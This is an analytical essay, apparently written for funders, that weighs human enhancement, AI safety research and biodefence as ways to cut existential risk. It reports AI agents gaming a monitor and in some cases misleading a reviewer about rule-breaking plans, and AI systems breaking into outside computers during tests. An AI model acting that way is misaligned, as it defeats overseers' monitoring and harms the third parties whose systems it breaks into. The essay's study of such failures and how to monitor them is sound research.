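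A small group could also use aligned AI to seize power. This could happen earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because the group would already have money, official positions or soldiers and would need less capable systems. Once the group had control, a later superintelligence would not restore the balance of power, because it would work for the group.

Forethought lists power-sharing agreements as one of the solutions that have to come early, because a country that has already won the race to superintelligence has no reason to sign one. Suppose two countries are still racing, and the weaker one has a 20% chance of winning. Both might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything, since even a small share of the resulting wealth would be enormous.

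Good advice from an aligned system doesn't help if people cannot or will not take it. Government departments often have strict rules about software, and officials who handle secrets may have to wait for tools that others already use. Treaties take years to negotiate, partly because leaders need time to trust each other. A risk that AI could remove in principle may therefore remain for several years after the first aligned system exists.

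The last problem is a future that is safe but much worse than it could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought argue that a society could be peaceful, free and rich and still lose most of the value it might have had. For example, it could mistreat animals or conscious computer programs, or be wrong about how many people there should be. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several such factors. If so, a society that got each of five factors half right would achieve only about 3% of the possible value (0.5⁵).

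One reply is that such a fragile future would be hard to improve. Getting one of the five factors completely right would only raise the total from 3% to 6%. But if people with time and good information tend to agree on what is valuable, the future could be very good without much help, and preventing disruption would matter more. MacAskill accepts a version of this point. The whole argument also depends on a contested view of which futures are worth having.

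Because of these dangers, an option can still have some value in the first case. Suppose enhanced people would be a tenth as useful there as in the second case, because they would help governments avoid some of these mistakes. Their c would effectively rise from 50% to 54% (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1). This change is small, and would be large only for someone who thinks most of the danger remains after alignment.

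### Halving c in the worked example

Now suppose the funder becomes more optimistic and thinks that others have a 65% chance of solving alignment. The second case shrinks to 25%, and the third stays at 10%. Halving c for enhancement and AI safety research, while leaving biodefence as it was, gives these results:

| | Human enhancement | AI safety research | Biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| c: the outcome still depends on it | 25% | 25% | 50% |
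| s × t × c × e | 3.75 basis points | 2.7 basis points | 3.6 basis points |
| h: added risk | 2 basis points | 0.5 basis points | 0 |
| Expected reduction | 1.75 basis points | 2.2 basis points | 3.6 basis points |

The original order is reversed. Enhancement loses more than two-thirds of its expected benefit, because its harm stays the same while everything else halves. If c fell below about 13%, the enhancement grant would do more harm than good. For AI safety research, the threshold is about 5%.

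Leaving c at 50% for biodefence may be too generous, because c is the chance that no other measure has already made pandemics harmless, and aligned AI could design defences that do so. If optimism about alignment also halved c for biodefence, to 25%, its expected reduction would fall to 1.8 basis points. AI safety research would then rank first, with biodefence and enhancement almost level behind it. Biodefence stays first only if its c is above about 31%.

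The same problem appears if we look at how long a defence would be useful. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 3% over a century, or about 3 basis points a year if the risk is even. A project that halved this would need twenty years to remove the 30 basis points in the worked example. If aligned AI supplied something better after five years, the project would remove only 7.5, and the grant's expected reduction would be 0.9 basis points, the lowest of the three. (A funder should make this correction through e or through c, but not both.)

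But the risk may not be spread evenly over time. If AI makes bioweapons much easier to produce before anyone has aligned superintelligence, those five years could contain far more than 15 basis points of pandemic risk. The value of biodefence therefore depends on whether aligned AI ever comes, how long it takes, and how dangerous the wait is.

### If today's researchers would fail

The same three cases can support the opposite conclusion. Someone who thinks others have only a 10% chance of solving alignment has another 30 percentage points to divide between the second and third cases, and the conclusion depends heavily on how they divide them.

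Suppose they believe that people today can't solve alignment but much abler people could. For enhancement, the probability of the second case then rises to 80%, and the grant reduces risk by 10 basis points (15 × 0.8 − 2). For ordinary AI safety research, most of the probability moves to the third case. With a c of 10%, the safety grant reduces risk by only 0.6 basis points. Enhancement therefore looks better relative to safety research when present researchers seem less likely to solve alignment.

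But pessimism about alignment does not strengthen the case for enhancement if it extends to more capable researchers. If they would probably fail too, so that c for enhancement is 15%, the grant reduces risk by only 0.25 basis points. A pessimist who favours enhancement therefore has to believe both that present researchers will fail and that more capable ones would succeed. Evidence that alignment is hard supports the first belief but counts somewhat against the second.

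This reasoning applies to anything that could change who or what works on alignment, including AI systems that do the research. It also applies to a pause, which might give ordinary researchers enough time to solve the problem.

### The time of perils

Preventing a disaster is worth much more if humanity then has a long and safe future than if another disaster is likely to follow. So far, this report has counted a basis point of risk the same in both cases. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations in the universe go through such a period and that some do not survive it.

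Aligned AI is one of the main reasons to believe that existential risk will eventually become very low. *Time of perils*, an online reference entry, lists the researcher Carl Shulman's arguments for this view. He argues that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, among many other things, and that settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. He also argues that advanced technology could keep good policies in place. For example, AI could enforce a treaty for billions of years that bans war with weapons of mass destruction.

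The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this hypothesis. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model, which comes from Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, this is only four centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999.

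Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of survival rises by f × r. If v is the value of one century of human life, surviving is worth v ÷ r, which includes this century and everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives f × v, so the value of the cut doesn't depend on r. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, and removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

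This is a serious problem for the totals in Bostrom's argument. He gets 10¹⁶ future lives by assuming that humanity lasts a billion years, with a billion lives in each century. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, surviving this one would give an average of only five centuries, or five billion lives, which is two million times fewer. A risk that stays high leaves much less future to protect, which weakens the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority, although people who think the risk is high often see that as a reason for such priority.

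Other changes to the model do not help much. If the value of each century is proportional to its number, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, which nobody knows how to do, is worth five-ninths of a century's value.

The time of perils makes far more difference. The table shows, in centuries of human life, the value of the same cut in risk, from 20% to 18% for this century only. That value depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk is afterwards.

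| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

In the simple model, the cut in risk is worth 0.1 centuries. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, it is worth 160 centuries, or 1,600 times as much. If there are fifty dangerous centuries, the later safety adds almost nothing because humanity is so unlikely to reach it. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. The person should try hard to survive if the danger lasts one weekend, but if it lasts a year, they are very unlikely to survive whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

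### Whether the danger will really end

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly or far enough. Humanity might become wiser, for instance by uniting, but the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than the increase in the number of people under one government. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's population, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either of theirs does now. Richer societies might also spend more on safety. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner supports this, but it treats consumption as the main source of risk, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous as well, since a device for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

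Settling other planets would help against some disasters but not much against the worst ones. Harris explains in a summary of the paper that settlement is unlikely to protect people from misaligned AI or bioterrorism.

The biggest gap in Thorstad's case is the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, which he sets aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. A commenter on Harris's summary objected that AGI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another defended the omission, arguing that one paper cannot settle everything and that the hope of AI permanently fixing all dangers is itself unproven. Thorstad has shown that the highest estimates of the value of reducing risk require a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one, but not that aligned AI could not bring this about.

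*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues against treating the risk from AI as constant. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a single transition that people either survive or don't. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would give humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which the reply considers far too low. It suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, makes humanity safe for good. Its author admits in the comments that this figure is just a subjective judgement.

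Suppose there is a 5% chance that two dangerous centuries will be followed by a risk of only 0.1% per century, and that otherwise the simple model is right. The cut in risk is then worth about 0.9 centuries (0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.1), nine times as much as in the simple model. This would make reducing existential risk very valuable, though not so valuable that nothing else matters. If the chance were one in 100,000 instead of 5%, it would add almost nothing to the simple model's estimate.

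Bernard tries to make that chance easier to judge by listing 18 premises that a strong version of the argument might need. They fall into four groups:

- Existential risk is high now, mostly because of misaligned AI, and people can reduce it.
- Aligned AI would make the risk very low and keep it there. It would have to solve the other risks, stop misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall under the control of bad actors, and there must be no unknown dangers.
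- The future would be large and good, for animals and digital minds as well as people.
- The right moral view adds up the value of lives and gives future ones substantial weight.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be about one in 260,000. Bernard warns readers not to put much weight on these numbers. The premises are not independent, because an AI system able to prevent pandemics would probably also be good at stopping misaligned AI, and some may not be necessary. The result also depends heavily on the probability assumed for each premise; at 95% each, it would be about 40%. The list is more useful for showing where optimists need better evidence. For example, there has been little research on whether aligned AI would remain aligned forever.

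Many of the premises do not affect the choice between ways of reducing existential risk. If future lives matter less than Bostrom supposed, enhancement, AI safety research and biodefence all lose value. The time of perils hypothesis mainly affects whether a donor should prefer any of these to fighting malaria or poverty, and a donor who cares only about people alive today can ignore it.

The chance that alignment would be solved anyway affects the comparison when one danger comes before another. Preventing extinction by a pandemic in 2035 leads to a long future only if AI goes well later. A pandemic grant therefore protects nearly twice as much expected future if the chance of that is 90% than if it is 50%. Optimism about alignment both strengthens and weakens the case for biodefence, because aligned AI would give the people saved by today's defences a much longer future but would also make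 those defences obsolete sooner.

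## Working on AI directly

In the worked example, spending $100 million on AI safety research reduces existential risk by 4.9 basis points in expectation. That result depends on a 2% chance that the money makes the work succeed where it would otherwise fail. In 2026, the field's philanthropic funding roughly tripled, AI systems began to do some alignment research, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own development. These events give reasons both to raise and to lower the 2% estimate.

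### Research, rules and delay

Technical alignment researchers change how a model learns, test it in staged situations that encourage misbehaviour, or design monitoring to catch it sabotaging its work. People working on governance try to make every developer use existing safety methods, through laws, audits and international agreements. Slowing AI development gives researchers and governments more time.

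Each way of working on AI directly is worth more when the others succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that a reliable alignment method exists when companies need it, and a 50% chance that every leading company would then use it. The chance of both is 30%. Raising the first chance by ten percentage points would increase this to 35%, and raising the second by ten points instead would increase it to 36%. If companies were certain to ignore the method, better research would not increase the chance of both at all.

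Some proposals combine rules with delay. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law covering the companies that build the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally, and they report serious incidents.
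- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

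Amodei would let a qualified agency choose those levels and proposes none himself. This leaves unanswered the hardest question, which is how much safety is enough for a given capability.

### People and money

By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, including about 600 in technical research. In 2022 there were about 400, including 300 in technical research. Such counts miss many academics. An AI classifier labelled 954 papers from 2026 as frontier AI safety, but only 150 of them had a link to a known safety organisation or funder.

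Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the main philanthropic funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
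| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Sum of the rows | about $0.57 billion | about $1.85 billion |

Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general. But the other funders' total grew even faster than Coefficient's, from about $160 million to $850 million. Funding has grown much more since the field's early years. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019.

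AI companies have far more to spend than the funders in the table. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is about 44 times what those funders together expect to give this year. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic can spread the money over several years and will spend some of it on safety. The table also leaves out what AI companies pay their own safety staff.

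### Whether returns are falling

Cotton-Barratt's model, in the simplified form that divides by annual spending, suggests that growth in spending from $0.57 billion to $1.85 billion would cut the value of an extra dollar by about 70%. If the 2% in the worked example described the field at its 2025 size, s would now be about 0.6%, and the grant would reduce risk by 1.1 basis points. Biodefence, at 3.6 basis points, would be a much better choice. But the model assumes that the problem and the research methods stay the same, and both changed in 2026.

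Grant rounds give more direct evidence. In the summer of 2026, a new initiative called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects and it funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding 58 more would have cost under $2 million, about a thousandth of the year's philanthropic total. The field therefore seems to be shorter of people who can find and assess small projects than of money. Coefficient has also advertised for people to found new safety organisations, offering the largest ones $200 million or more, which suggests it has trouble finding enough places to spend its money.

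A donor who gives $1 million to a large organisation that Coefficient already supports may only save Coefficient $1 million, but a donor with time to examine small projects may still find good ones that nobody else would fund.

### What automated researchers can do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Anthropic staff helped to run the experiment, which used agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

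For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. It could see how the other agents' methods had performed before trying again. The score was a geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

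The agents improved the models on all ten failures, including on tests that they had never seen, and their methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

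This comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so is subject to the optimizer's curse. Chen and colleagues make the same points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also found that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. But the agents still relied on earlier human work. Without the survey of past research, they closed 21% of the gap to perfect behaviour on flattery instead of 29%, although each figure comes from a single run.

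In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This offers some hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, but the score covers only the same ten failures.

All ten failures already had good tests, without which the agents couldn't have measured their progress. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The monitor might miss an agent that tried harder to hide what it was doing.

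### What is left for people to do

If AI can invent and test methods this cheaply, a grant that pays people to do the same work will achieve little. The case for more human researchers then depends on whether there is work that AI cannot be trusted to do alone.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging the research is such a task. If automated research failed to find a solution, people would know and could hold the next system back. It would be worse if the research looked convincing but contained an error that neither people nor AI systems noticed, because the company would then go ahead with false confidence. Benchmarks offer limited protection, since much alignment research deals with questions that have no agreed test. For example, even if a model behaves well in a thousand staged emergencies, somebody still has to judge whether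 it would behave well in a real one.

The value of another researcher can depend heavily on which parts of the work AI can do. Suppose a team of ten produces ten results a year, and each result takes 0.8 of a person's year to produce and 0.2 to check. If AI takes over production and people only check, the same team can handle 50 results a year, and an eleventh person adds five results instead of one. But if AI can also do the checking reliably, the eleventh person adds almost nothing.

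The 2026 evidence supports the first possibility more than the second, because Chen and colleagues showed that automation worked where people had already built the tests. But checking research whose flaws both its authors and other AI systems have missed takes skill that a newcomer may need years to acquire. Short timelines therefore favour paying experienced researchers to switch topics, or paying people to build new tests, over training many beginners.

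### Incidents and slowdowns in 2026

Some safety work requires no new science. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The consequences so far have been minor, but it is more worrying that the companies were slow to notice. Anthropic identified its three cases in a review of 141,000 test runs. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its systems had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

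Better monitoring and containment might have caught much of this earlier, so this kind of safety work looks very tractable. But most of it has to happen inside AI companies, where a philanthropist's money makes little difference. UA.News reports that Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work.

The incidents also strengthened calls to slow down. An open letter had already asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. That month, OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

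On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing smaller experiments. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

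If AGI has a 16% chance of arriving each year, delaying it by six weeks makes a given project about 2 percentage points more likely to finish before AGI arrives (0.16 × 6 ÷ 52). For the AI safety grant in the worked example, t would rise from 90% to 92%, which adds about 0.1 basis points. A delay helps every safety project, so its total value is much greater. But if rivals carry on, a six-week delay at one company postpones AGI by less than six weeks, and perhaps not at all.

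This is why both companies want common rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientists restrained their own DNA research in 1975, but that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Advocacy for slowing AI is therefore unlikely to succeed but could have a large effect, and a funder can value it in the same way as any other project of that kind.

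### How safety work can add risk

Alignment work can speed up capabilities, as Nielsen warns. Revenue from a more reliable model also helps fund the next one. Automated alignment research is a newer source of this problem, because a system that proposes training methods, tests them and keeps the best could improve a model's abilities as easily as its honesty. Chen and colleagues themselves expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

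One reply is that AI companies would develop such tools anyway, so safety researchers who use them add little to the danger. This is convincing for tools that companies already have strong commercial reasons to build, but much weaker for a technique that a safety team publishes years before anyone else would have found it. Funders can lower h by preferring work with little commercial use or by asking researchers to withhold results that would mainly advance AI capabilities.

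Another objection concerns companies that build advanced AI to make it safe. The alignment researcher Sam Bowman defends this approach in *The Checklist*, arguing that a company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Amodei adds that a leading company can set standards that its rivals copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence also makes others race, and that a company could set an example from second place. Bowman's point justifies access to advanced models, but it doesn't show that a safety-minded company has to be first to build them. Outside researchers could also get access through the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes.

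Slowing AI development also carries risks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If only careful companies slowed down, careless ones would take the lead. Rules can also protect the companies that help to write them, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of wanting such protection. His proposal to exempt smaller companies answers part of this criticism.

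### Whether AI should get nearly everything

Some people think AI should receive almost all the resources for reducing existential risk. AI has the highest risk estimates of any cause, the time left to act may be short, and an AI catastrophe would make success against other dangers pointless. Even $1.85 billion is little compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. At least one funder already comes close to doing this. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI.

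The opposing view is that AI can be the largest risk even if AI safety isn't the best use of the next dollar. In the worked example, the AI safety grant falls behind biodefence if s drops from 2% to about 1.5%. If returns are inversely proportional to spending, a one-third increase in the field's budget would cause that drop, and the budget has grown by far more. The size of capability spending doesn't refute this view, because it indicates how hard the problem may be, not how much an extra safety grant would achieve.

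The crowding argument is strongest for research with clear tests, where AI agents now compete with people, and for large organisations that several funders are willing to support. It is weakest for work that requires independence from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would have a conflict of interest in funding an audit of OpenAI or a campaign to slow it down. Coefficient gives away its shares in AI companies by default to avoid such conflicts, and Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting rival AI companies to accept independently supervised inspections of one another. A donor with no financial interest in AI might achieve more by adding to that prize than by funding another team to improve scores on public benchmarks.

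## Human enhancement and brain-computer interfaces

Some people who worry about AI doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment, however much money they had. They would rather support human intelligence amplification, meaning methods that make living or future people substantially better at solving hard problems. The grant for this work ranks first in the worked example, on the assumption that success could cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. Whether success would reduce risk that much depends on what the smarter people choose to do.

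### How smarter people might help

TsviBT wants there to be many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion would be that able by chance, so probably nobody alive is. He thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades it may have. He does not aim even higher because every further change to how human brains develop adds risk.

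The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares ask for less in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, published on the website of their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might recognise their own blind spots and develop a theory good enough to align AI on the first critical attempt. They prefer enhanced people to opaque machines because humans share basic motivations, can usually follow one another's reasoning, and have some ability to tell who is kind.

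Smarter people might also help without solving alignment, for example by negotiating better treaties. If human scientists were curing diseases quickly, there would be less reason to rush towards AGI. TsviBT, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), adds that AI developers can now dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI than they do. Developers would find this harder if thousands of obviously cleverer and better-informed people agreed that AGI was too dangerous to build.

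A few dozen enhanced people might be enough to find a theory of alignment, but replacing the medical progress that people hope to get from AGI could take millions. A small group is much more likely than a large one to exist before AGI, so the case for enhancement depends mainly on what a small group could achieve.

### Enhancement first or AI first

Yudkowsky once argued against relying on enhancement. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares improving a human brain with inflating a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building the aircraft is easier, and both projects require an understanding of flight. His main example was running a scanned brain as software and then upgrading it. This would require more computing power than a brain has and detailed knowledge of how brains produce intelligence, and anyone who had both could probably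 have built AI already.

This argument is much weaker against genetic methods, which copy gene variants from clever people without anyone needing to know how those variants work. But Yudkowsky had other objections. The brain evolved to work within narrow limits, so large changes might drive people insane. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 achieves no more than recruiting someone who already has that IQ. Regulators might forbid the experiments, and even geniuses need years to learn their subject. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented people built safe AI first, but he would not stop working on alignment to wait for them.

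Wei Dai took the other side in *Some thoughts on singularity strategies* (2011). He thought building a safe superintelligence must require some minimum level of intelligence, and building an unsafe one must require another. People today seem to barely reach the second level, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the two were the same. He therefore suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of von Neumann's ability, while trying to delay AI until they grew up.

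Dai also thought that the danger of building an unsafe AI by accident first rises and then falls as the builders become more able. Builders with little ability cannot make a powerful system, and extremely able ones would notice the danger. If today's researchers are near the level of ability where the danger is greatest, trying to build safe AI now is itself risky, because their ideas might leak to careless rivals and their example might encourage others to compete.

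Several readers disagreed. One argued that knowledge accumulates, which is why people with much the same brains invented both windmills and space shuttles, so alignment might need more time instead of more intelligence. Dai replied that what matters is what people can do within about a century, since someone will probably create a superintelligence by then. Another reader thought that commercial and political pressure would produce unsafe AI before enhanced children could grow up. Dai answered that ordinary alignment research would probably be too slow as well, because safe AI is at least as hard to build as unsafe AI, whereas the difficulty of enhancement doesn't depend on the difficulty of building AI.

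By 2023 Yudkowsky had come much closer to Dai's position. He said in an interview that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on enhancing human intelligence. But he called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last attempt, and did not expect genetically engineered people to arrive in time. The book's website currently has a page inviting scientists, funders and policymakers to help, with the caveat that success is neither easy nor guaranteed.

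Yudkowsky changed his advice mostly because he lost hope in ordinary alignment research, not because of new evidence that enhancement would be quick. His 2008 objection about timing still applies unless governments stop AI first. TsviBT also favours enhancement but lists deference to Yudkowsky among his reasons, so their agreement should count for less than two independent opinions.

### Choosing between embryos

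Embryo selection is the only genetic method of enhancement already in use. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many gene variants to produce a polygenic score. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Companies sell this mainly as a way to avoid disease, but a score can also predict intelligence.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much embryo selection might eventually raise IQ. They assumed a good predictor could detect differences between a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would add about 11.5 points.

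Existing predictors detect less; TsviBT cites one that explains 12% of the variation in IQ across a population. About half of the genetic variation in a population appears between siblings, so the IQs this predictor gives for sibling embryos would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points (15 × √(0.12 × 0.5)). The right-hand column uses that figure.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | With a predictor that explains 12% |
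|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 IQ points | 2.1 IQ points |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Even the gains in the right-hand column may be too high. A score can partly reflect differences between families, such as wealth, which don't help distinguish embryos with the same parents. Most couples also get fewer than ten usable embryos. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues calculated an average gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. By 2026, predictors had improved enough for some couples to gain half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, but a typical couple would still gain less.

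These are averages, and a score leaves most of the variation in IQ unexplained. With the 12% predictor, a child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 65% of the time.

Small IQ gains do little to produce exceptional researchers. If one child in ten gained 6 points, the number of people with an IQ of at least 160 would rise by about 40%. If only one child in a hundred gained 45 points, it would be about 51 times as large. Both figures assume that IQ follows a normal distribution and that the children are otherwise typical. People who want enhancement to help with alignment therefore care much more about strong methods, even if few families use them.

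Repeating the selection could produce larger gains. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryo, combine them with those of other selected embryos, and choose again from the resulting embryos, without waiting for anyone to be born. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. Nobody can yet make human eggs and sperm this way, and the effects of the genetic variants might not add up over so large a range.

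### Editing and assembling genomes

TsviBT considers germline engineering the method most likely to work. The aim is to produce a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants linked to high intelligence. Scientists could edit the genes of stem cells, pick the best chromosomes from several donors, or repeat in a dish the gene shuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm. He guesses that the last method would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months per genome, if someone develops the necessary cell cultures.

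The main unsolved problem is getting the epigenome right. The epigenome is the set of chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry marks that a stem cell grown in a laboratory lacks, and wrong marks can cause serious developmental disorders. Scientists do not fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs, or how to give them to a cell. Some proposals would avoid part of the problem by taking chromosomes from natural eggs or sperm.

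An older objection to all such methods is that evolution would already have made people cleverer if it could have done so without drawbacks. TsviBT accepts this constraint, known as Algernon's law, but thinks there are ways to overcome it. A brain that used much more energy would have been a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but it barely matters when food is plentiful. Parents may also want more intelligence than evolution selected for, since evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants. This is a reasonable answer for energy use, but it is less reassuring about mental illness, which still matters to people with plenty of food.

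His estimate that germline engineering would add about 50 IQ points also falls well short of his own goal of 205. An average child would reach about 150, more than three standard deviations too low. The method would have to become much stronger, or start from families who are already exceptional. The modest version of the proposal, which aims for people slightly more able than the best scientists in history, is therefore much easier to believe than the version that requires one-in-a-trillion minds.

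Editing the brain cells of living adults would be quicker than germline editing but harder, because an adult brain contains billions of cells and a germline editor has to change only one. Nobody has a good way to deliver the editing machinery to enough brain cells, and the editors can damage DNA. Many relevant genes act in childhood and have little effect later. TsviBT's optimistic limit for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

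He also describes drugs that might make an adult brain learn like a child's, and surgery to add more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. Both remain speculative. Childhood learning may depend on long-range connections that adult brains have lost, and transplanted neurons might not join existing circuits. He expects very little from ordinary measures such as sleep, brain training and existing drugs. Removing lead from water is well worth doing because it prevents harm, but it does not create extraordinary abilities.

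### Connecting brains

Today's brain-computer interfaces help paralysed people to move a cursor, type or speak through a computer. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes, and said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes, and surgeons thread it into a blood vessel beside the brain. Ten people had received one by 2025. These implants restore lost abilities, and no trial has found that an implant makes a healthy person better at solving hard problems.

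TsviBT doubts that connecting a brain to an ordinary computer would do so, because nobody knows what the computer should calculate to help a person think. He is more hopeful about connecting one part of a brain to another. White matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's. It takes a lot of energy and space, so humans probably would not have evolved so much of it unless it mattered for thinking. Metal wires or optical fibres could carry signals faster than nerves and take up less room.

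He guesses that this would need more than a million connections to have a major effect. The bridge between the two halves of the brain has about 200 million fibres, so a million more would be a small addition. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which is tolerable with a thousand electrodes but not with a million. They also miss much of the two-way signalling between neurons that may be important for learning.

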